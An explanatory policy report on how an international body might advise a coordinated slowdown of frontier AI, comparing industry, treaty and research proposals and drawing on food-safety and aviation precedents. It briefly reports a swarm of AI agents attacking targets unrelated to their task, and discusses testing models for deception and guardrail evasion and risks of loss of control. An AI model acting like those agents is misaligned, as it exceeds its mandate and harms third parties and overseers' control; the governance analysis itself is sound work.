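# Designing an international body that could advise a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI

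## What would it mean for an international body to advise a slowdown?

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose AI models, and systems built on them, at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. In 2026 people at those companies began to ask publicly for a way to slow down together. In June OpenAI called for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to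 develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that someone who thinks a slowdown is premature can still want the ability to carry one out.

The experts on an international advisory body would follow frontier AI development, judge whether it had gotten ahead of the work on safety, and recommend that governments or companies slow down if it had. Those governments and companies would have no legal duty to comply.

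Lawmakers have already had to define frontier AI. California's 2025 law covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, if their training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date as the frontier advances. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead refers to systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". This description does not go out of date, but somebody has to judge which systems are highly capable.

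### Slowdown, pause and moratorium

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the rate at which capabilities advance, while some development continues. OpenAI described one in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023): the leading developers could agree, with a new organisation behind the agreement, to limit the growth of capability at the frontier to a certain rate per year. Suppose that capability, on some index that everyone accepts, would otherwise double every year, and that the cap allows growth of 50 percent. Companies go on training and selling models, but the doubling now takes a little over 20 months. (The index is the hard part.)

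Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "pacing". As he describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), companies would take enough time to align their models (make them reliably do what people intend), and outside evaluators would confirm the result. Training and technical progress would not halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

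A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity. The best-known proposal is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. A pause can therefore stop one activity completely while most of the field continues its work.

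A moratorium is a formally agreed stop that lasts until a set date or until someone finds that a condition has been met. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not pause quickly. A later statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, seeks a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Neither condition has a date, so the ban could last a very long time, and some person or institution would have to declare it over.

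Companies can also delay a single step, as Anthropic did at three points in November 2026. It paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It moved the start of pretraining, the first big stage of building a model, from November to January for its next Claude model, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Holding back a release gives the public and other companies time to prepare, but the developer can meanwhile use the model in-house to build its successor. If the worry is that AI is speeding up AI research, the 14-day wait addresses it more directly, though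 the wait is short.

### Recursive self-improvement

That worry is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. People once wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and decided what to try next. As models take over more of this work, each better model helps produce the next one sooner, and the next one can take over more still. The mathematician I. J. Good argued as early as 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts.

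In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the end point of the process as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that "we are not there yet". Its models were already writing most of its code and could run a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person, but people were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

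The companies use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. In September 2026 Amodei applied the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. That same month Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, kept the term for a fully autonomous process and said that it "is not happening today", though AI was already accelerating parts of the research. The two were describing much the same facts, so an international body that promised to act "when recursive self-improvement begins" would get opposite answers from them about whether it had begun. The broad sense is more useful for policy because AI development can speed up long before it becomes fully autonomous.

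Amodei's change of mind helps explain why the pace of AI became a question for governments. Amodei thought calls to pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. By September 2026, Amodei thought two things had changed. AI was advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei argued that models now offered plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

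The underlying problem is that AI speeds up coding and experiments, while much of the checking, like lawmaking, still moves at human speed. Anthropic reported that human review of code had already become a bottleneck inside the company. When output outpaces review, a developer can check less carefully, find a faster way to check, or slow the output. Lehane put some hope in faster checking and wanted automated researchers to work on alignment as well as capability. But Lehane also wrote that if companies cannot meet certain safety bars without slowing capability growth, the bars should come first.

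The acceleration may not go as far as Anthropic expects. Anthropic itself allowed that progress could level off or run short of chips and electricity, though it thought this unlikely. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found in Anthropic's account "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as nearly able to build itself. The description may still be right, but those reasons are grounds for having someone outside the company judge it.

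### Why a willing company may refuse to slow alone

A company might prefer that every developer slow down rather than race. But if it slows down alone, it loses customers, staff and investment, and the danger hardly shrinks because its rivals reach the same capabilities anyway. Anthropic made this point when it wrote that a pause by a single lab is "achievable immediately" but mostly changes who is in front. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to keep going, because stopping would put someone less careful in the lead. Every company can sincerely reason this way.

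Governments face the same problem. Ho and colleagues argued that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, while the harm from accidents or misuse can cross borders. Each country therefore bears some of the risk when others rush, and gains little by being cautious alone. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone acts sensibly but the group gets a result that none of its members wanted. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the industry's own leaders were coming to see their position this way. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

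The pressure leaves companies some room to slow down. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks shows that a leading company can withstand losing some weeks by choice, but it provides little evidence about whether any company could withstand losing a year.

The companies could try to agree on a slowdown among themselves. State lawmakers behind three American frontier AI laws urged them to work together in a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), which called coordinated pacing probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The companies would also have to trust each other. Anthropic said it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers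 at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. It added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could gain an advantage.

Advice from an international body would help with one part of this problem. It could give every company and government the same threshold and date at the same time, so that none of them had to guess when the others would move. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. Companies and governments would still need some form of verification to know whether the others had complied.

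### Where an international body gets its powers

An international body has only the powers that states give it. States can found an organisation by treaty, which binds the states that join. They can also act through an existing organisation, as they did in 1972 when the UN General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme by resolution. Or they can simply meet as a group. The literature review *International AI Institutions* counts all of these as international institutions, from formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, to loose groups such as the G7 and the G20.

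The body's most important feature for a slowdown is whether it can bind governments or only make recommendations. A government that ignores a recommendation may damage its reputation, but it violates a legal obligation only if it ignores a binding decision. The United Nations has organs of both kinds. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to member states on most questions, while the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. Most international bodies are like the General Assembly and can generally only recommend. States are slow to grant binding powers, and *International AI Institutions* notes that US policy has been moving away from treaties and towards nonbinding agreements.

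The legal difference is sharper than the practical one. States sometimes break binding obligations, and few international bodies can force them to stop. Recommendations, meanwhile, sometimes work. Lawyers use the term "soft law" for informal standards of behaviour that no court enforces. *International AI Institutions* observes that such norms can still carry force, though they are less precise and harder to enforce than binding law.

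International obligations mostly fall on states, so a developer in California or Beijing would not normally have to obey a binding decision until its own government had turned it into a law or an order. An international body can send a recommendation directly to the company, which has some value when capabilities change within months.

### What "advise" can mean

People would use the word "advice" for several different actions. Suppose the body finds that AI systems do most of the research work at the leading companies. It could publish only that finding. It could add that present methods of oversight will not keep up, and that a cap on capability growth would lower the risk. Or it could write to five companies and their governments by name, asking them to start no training run above a stated size before the first of March.

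A scientific panel's job is to publish the facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Several proposals for AI follow this model. Ho and colleagues sketched a Commission on Frontier AI that would establish a scientific position on the risks and on "how they may be managed". Taking a position on managing the risks already goes some way towards spelling out what the facts imply for policy, and in practice the two are hard to separate. If a panel reports that a cap would halve some risk, readers will take the finding as a hint to adopt a cap, even though the panel has not recommended one.

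Telling named actors what to do, and when, is a different job from reporting on the science. Lehane wanted compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which a scientific report alone would not settle. Anthropic said a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Even a non-binding instruction to slow down has to specify these things, because a company that receives one will immediately ask why now, for how long and on whose judgement.

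## Who has proposed such a body, and what would each version do?

OpenAI made an early proposal in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. It could also limit how widely a developer deployed a system and set its level of security.

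The same post proposed the yearly cap on capability growth, described above, as a separate idea that the leading developers would agree on among themselves. The authority would therefore have had strong powers over single systems, while the decision to slow the whole frontier would have started with the companies. The three leaders gave no figure for the cap. They expected to begin with voluntary rules, which individual countries could then put into law.

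### OpenAI's plans in 2026

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal was vaguer. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) says there "should ultimately be an international organization that helps coordinate leading AI efforts", but does not say which countries would belong, which systems the organisation would cover or who would decide when to slow down. It describes only coordination, without the inspections and audits OpenAI proposed in 2023. Gizmodo's headline nevertheless called the proposed organisation a "watchdog", which suggests a body that inspects companies for wrongdoing.

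The same plan commits OpenAI to building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They argued that people will need this help to solve alignment. OpenAI was asking for a way to slow AI research while planning to automate more of its own. An international organisation would have to judge whether the help with alignment was worth the added speed.

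In September Lehane no longer mentioned an organisation. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules for the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, with startups and smaller developers exempt. Governments would agree on common measurements and on shared "safety bars" for deciding when to slow or stop. Countries can do this without a central body if each applies its own law and all use the same measurements. The September plan was therefore firmer than the June plan within the United States but proposed a looser international arrangement. Until such rules exist, the decision to slow or stop stays with the company. Lehane said OpenAI would do so for systems it could not sufficiently safeguard.

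### A standards body modelled on FINRA

In July, Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, published the most detailed plan from inside the industry, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States set up a Standards Body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that supervises American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It writes rules for the firms, examines their books, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA is often called a self-regulatory organisation, but much of its power comes from statute.

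Hassabis's Standards Body would also get most of its money from industry, so that it could hire leading technical experts and pay for large-scale testing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would choose benchmarks and class any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from and whether or not its developer had released it openly. Its staff would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test such models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safety guardrails.

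At first, companies would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis did not say when the tests would become mandatory or who would judge their reliability. Until then, the body would lack the legal compulsion that makes FINRA effective.

Hassabis mentioned a slowdown in a single clause, writing that the arrangement could become stricter in a serious enough situation, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Coordinating a slowdown means helping willing companies carry it out together, so the text does not go as far as giving a power to impose a pause. Hassabis did not say who would deem a slowdown necessary, or what would happen to a company that refused. The only penalty in the essay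 is exclusion from the US market, and it applies to a model that fails its tests.

The 30-day review would also come late for coordinating a slowdown, because the developer would already have finished most of the training. A body with that purpose would need to learn about models months earlier than one that only tests products. A company that kept a model in-house to speed up its own research might never submit it. The American framework would also have little power over a Chinese developer that sold nothing in the United States, although Hassabis hoped it would lead to shared international standards.

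### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed that same month, proposes work on "technical and governance tools" but does not propose a body. The technical tools might measure progress or check what a data centre is doing, and the governance tools might be a treaty, an agency or a contract between companies. It names no threshold and no country other than the United States.

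The statement's website counts 1,171 signatories, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. These people direct research at competing companies and would have to carry out any slowdown. Signatories' personal comments show how much their hopes differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Schulman wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Some signatories would probably not have signed a statement that specified a body and its powers. The signatures are good evidence that senior people want the option of slowing down, but little evidence of which institution they would accept.

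### Anthropic's proposals, from June to November

Anthropic published two proposals in June. *When AI builds itself* described the conditions under which the company would join a slowdown. Amodei's policy essay discussed what national governments should do. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how seriously frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow.

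*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a plan from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, under which outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computing power. The state could block or reverse a model's deployment if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Axios' headline, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), was accurate, but the plan gave this power to national governments and applied it only to deployment. A company could still have trained a dangerous model and used it privately.

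By September Amodei had turned to the speed of development itself and proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give embedded outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen in that order. As outlined, all three rely on companies and existing governments and include no new international organisation.

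Only the second step would slow anything down. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, but it is also the kind of collaboration most likely to conflict with competition law. A government or an international organisation could help by recommending the slowdown, so that companies would not have to settle its terms among themselves, though they might still need legal protection to act on it.

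In November Amodei offered five principles for American legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Three would give outsiders more information, through risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The principles also closed the gap in the June plan by letting the government block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process.

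The other two principles concern pace. One would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The other would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and allows the new model to be used for safety and security work from the first day. The Straits Times reported that the delay could grow over time.

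Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime.

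These are middle values from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last one is somewhat too low. They still suggest that restricting the use of new models in research slows progress more than postponing one training run does. They also suggest that the waiting period would fall far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September, so most of that time would have to come from the capability thresholds, a longer wait or an agreement with other countries.

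Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that American states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but found Anthropic's idea of high safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

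### Proposals with the power to stop development

Other researchers assume that governments must be able to order a stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would cover civilian and military models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether by companies or governments. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have created to test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. They would also examine each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. This would give them much earlier warning than Hassabis's 30-day review.

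In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give the network of institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In their more cautious detailed recommendations, the institutes decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and the states that joined the treaty "should ensure its development is paused". Development would therefore stop only after a government acted, and a government that disliked a finding might delay. If the treaty did not require states to act, the institutes would be an advisory body in the sense used here. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can be effective only if both the United States and China join.

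The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Several would allow only a single international laboratory to develop the most powerful systems, on everyone's behalf. Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception. Trager and others suggested an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would certify countries rather than models. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a government that ignored the rules would lose trade.

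A much stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the advance of general AI capabilities, possibly for decades. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) included the paper in its conference proceedings in July 2026.

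The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owned computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

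The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could train it without needing permission. A limit on computing power alone would therefore weaken every year. To enforce the research restriction, inspectors would have to monitor what researchers work on as well as what machines do, which is far more intrusive.

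Members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to include sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between governments. The drawbacks they list include the loss of useful AI capabilities and of the American lead. They think a halt by the United States alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

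The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", a long slowdown instead of a halt. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready. The plan centres on a joint regulatory regime between the two countries, according to *Introducing Plan A*. They would ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and verify that both complied.

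Change would still feel fast during this slowdown. By the mid-2030s, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work, according to the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

A critic objected in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no actual decision procedures and is "only half of a deal". The plan goes into detail about making all use of computing power visible to governments, but visibility does not settle what the two governments should do with the information. If American officials thought the next generation of models was safe and Chinese officials did not, the deal could break down even if nobody had cheated. An advisory body could help by supplying an assessment that both sides had agreed beforehand to take seriously.

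Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and the November principles are mainly domestic. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would be too short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or something like the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume American development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Starting with American law is reasonable if alignment is expected to take a year or two, but if it is expected to take ten, China needs to be involved from the beginning.

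Civil society groups called for a moratorium in September 2026. A moratorium would stop development on the first day, so a body would not need to watch for when to slow down. The hard judgement would come later, in deciding whether it is safe to resume, as with the superintelligence ban described earlier.

### How the proposals compare

None of these plans quite describes an international body with advisory power over the pace of AI. The organisation OpenAI proposed in June would be international, but nobody has said what it could do. Hassabis gave the Standards Body a clear job, but it would be American and would mostly test products before release. The safety institutes in the conditional treaty come closest, because they would judge the danger and leave governments to halt development, though the treaty would oblige those governments to act.

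| Proposal | Who would act | On which systems | With what force | Which countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | An international authority; developers agree on any growth cap | Projects above a capability or computing threshold | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment | International; members not named |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | An international organisation | "Leading AI efforts" | Coordination; powers not stated | Not stated |
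| Amodei's June plan, as described by Ryan | National governments, advised by independent assessors | Models above a computing threshold | Power to block or reverse deployment | Individual states, with democracies coordinating |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A US Standards Body | Models above benchmark thresholds | Voluntary tests, later a condition of US sale; could "coordinate" a slowdown | United States first |
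| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government, supporting an international effort | Automated AI development | None yet; asks for tools | United States named |
| Lehane, September 2026 | Congress; governments setting shared standards | The few leading laboratories | Mandatory in the US; compatible standards abroad | United States first |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then governments | Frontier companies | Voluntary at first; government support for limits on pace | Democracies, then authoritarian states if possible |
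| Amodei, November 2026 | US government and a qualified agency | Companies at or near the frontier | Binding: waiting period and power to block training or release | United States, with talks with China |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes judge; states pause | Models above a computing threshold | Binding on states | Must include the US and China |
| Scher and colleagues | US–China Executive Council and a technical body | Training above 10^22 operations; some research | Binding: ban above 10^24, sanctions and stronger measures | US and China first, then as many as possible |
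| Plan A, AI Futures Project | The US and Chinese governments | AI development that could lead to a runaway intelligence explosion | A verified deal | US and China |

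## What powers could the body hold, and how binding would its advice be?

A founding agreement would have to decide separately what the body may do and whether anyone has to obey it, though the plans for slowing AI down combine these decisions. For example, a treaty could require companies to report accidents to the body but allow it only to ask them to pause.

Comparisons with existing agencies tend to blur how binding a new body's powers would be, because each agency has several powers, some much more binding than others. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized three such proposals in July. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, with power from the first day to block a model's release. Hassabis wanted an equivalent of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. Altman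 wanted a US-led "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries.

### From collecting reports to ordering a halt

The powers below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Power | What the body needs | What it can do if ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | A small staff; companies' consent or a law that makes them report | Publish the names of those who sent nothing |
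| Assess | Experts, secure computers, access to models and unpublished test results | Publish an assessment that marks the gaps |
| Warn publicly | Freedom to publish without asking governments first | Repeat the warning and brief governments |
| Classify a system as dangerous | Written criteria and an appeals procedure | Leave the label in place for regulators, insurers and customers to use |
| Recommend release or training dates | Companies' plans, months ahead | Ask for reasons and publish the refusal |
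| Recommend a slowdown or pause | Plans from every leading company; conditions for ending it | Ask governments to act |
| Inspect | A right of entry, by treaty, law or contract; trained inspectors | Report that a company or state shut it out |
| Certify | Reliable tests, and a market or government that demands the certificate | Withhold or withdraw the certificate |
| Order a halt | A treaty, and national laws that make the order enforceable | Call on member states for sanctions |

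Even collecting reports works poorly if reporting is voluntary, because the body would probably hear most from the companies with the least to hide.

The United Nations already has two institutions near the top of the table. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither is responsible for telling companies when to release a model.

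The body would need little legal basis to issue a public warning, but it would have to judge carefully when to issue one and how much detail to include. A detailed warning about an unreleased model could show attackers what to look for, and a few false alarms would make the next warning easy to dismiss.

Classification puts a formal label on a system or its developer. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer that builds a capable enough model becomes a "Frontier Lab", a title he expects to carry "significant prestige". Companies would compete for that title but dispute a label that marked their model as dangerous, so the body would need written criteria and an appeals procedure.

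Inspectors need permission to enter. Nuclear inspectors have it because states agreed to let them in.

Certification would shift the burden of proof to companies. A company would have to show that its system is safe before proceeding, whereas a body that issues warnings has to show that a system is dangerous, and development continues while it is unsure. Scholefield and colleagues found researchers divided over who should bear this burden. Righetti wants tests that would plainly convince policymakers of a danger, such as a trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Their rule would be more cautious, but the tests may not be good enough to support it. In 2024 the British government's testing institute acknowledged that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

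### A six-month delay

Suppose embedded evaluators work at three companies, two American and one Chinese. In March the evaluators at each company report that its newest unreleased model can take over the control software of an electricity grid without human help. Grid operators will need months to repair the software. On 1 April the body concludes that the three companies should neither release these models nor train larger ones until 1 October.

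If this is a plain recommendation, like those the World Health Organization makes in health emergencies, the body writes to the three companies and their two governments, and nobody has to reply. The letter still has some effect, because each company knows that its rivals have received the same request with the same dates. If an American company releases its model anyway and someone uses it in an attack, the victims can cite the letter in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger. But two companies that agree to wait may be breaking competition law, because the letter gives them no exemption. If the third company releases its model in May, the body can only criticise it.

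Under a duty to comply or explain, each recipient has to delay or publish its reasons for not delaying within, say, 14 days. Companies listed in London have followed a code of good governance on this basis since the 1990s. The body can check the reasons it receives. One company might reply that it has trained the dangerous skill out of its model, and evaluators can test that claim. Another might show that grid operators can finish their repairs in three months, and the body could then shorten the delay. A third might cite national security and give no details, so the body also needs the right to say publicly that an answer is inadequate.

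### How food standards gained force

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies founded in the early 1960s, writes international food standards, such as limits on pesticide residues in fruit. Countries are free not to adopt these standards, but since 1995 they have had legal weight through the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement). The agreement covers the rules that WTO members apply to trade to protect human, animal and plant health.

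Under the SPS Agreement, a country's rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to the Codex standard. A country may set a stricter rule if it has scientific grounds, including a risk assessment. If the stricter rule limits another member's exports, that member can ask for the reasons, and the country must give them. The exporting member can also start a formal dispute, in which a WTO panel should consult scientific experts. Codex Alimentarius says its standards have become "an integral part of the legal framework" for trade.

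This made writing standards much more contentious. In 1995 the Commission adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The European Community banned such beef. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won, because Europe had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The voluntary standard had helped expose Europe to retaliatory tariffs, but Europe kept the ban.

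The SPS Agreement mainly limits rules that are too strict, since its purpose is to keep trade open. A slowdown needs pressure on governments that do too little. The agreement's presumption that a country following the standard is acting lawfully would still be useful in the grid case. Governments could agree that any country which keeps the three models off its market until October, on the body's advice, complies with trade law. National laws could create a similar presumption for competition law, so that the companies could wait together without fear of prosecution.

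The other device applies when scientific evidence is insufficient. The SPS Agreement then lets a country act provisionally, provided it looks for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Three similar reports from evaluators in one month might well be this kind of incomplete evidence. A government that imposed a delay on these terms would have to keep testing, which would make it harder to extend the delay out of habit.

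### Standards that bind unless a state opts out

Some international rules, such as the moratorium on commercial whaling, bind every member that does not object. Aviation has a milder version. Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), made up of 36 elected states, adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences and airworthiness. These take effect unless a majority of all member states disapproves.

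A single state can still depart from a standard, but Article 38 obliges it to tell ICAO how its practice differs, either immediately or, if the standard has just changed, within 60 days. ICAO must then tell every other state. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) accordingly calls the standards "presumptively binding". ICAO also publishes Recommended Practices, which are weaker. Article 38 does not require states to report departures from these, though ICAO urges them to. One organisation can thus issue both firm standards and softer advice, as long as everyone can tell them apart.

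If a state opts out of an ICAO standard, other states need not recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates where the requirements behind them fall below ICAO's minimum standards. If an aircraft did not meet the airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list how it fell short, and it needs permission from each foreign country it enters. An AI agreement could similarly require a developer that ignored a delay to disclose this to every foreign buyer and regulator.

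States have been bad at notifying ICAO of differences between their rules and its standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a 2013 paper, called the state of notification and publication "far from satisfactory". Many governments could not keep up with the number of amendments, and 52 percent of the states ICAO had audited had no formal training programmes for the staff involved. ICAO was also slow, in some instances publishing the differences an average of 22 months after an amendment had come into use. An AI body would deal with far fewer developers and governments, so it might avoid many of these problems.

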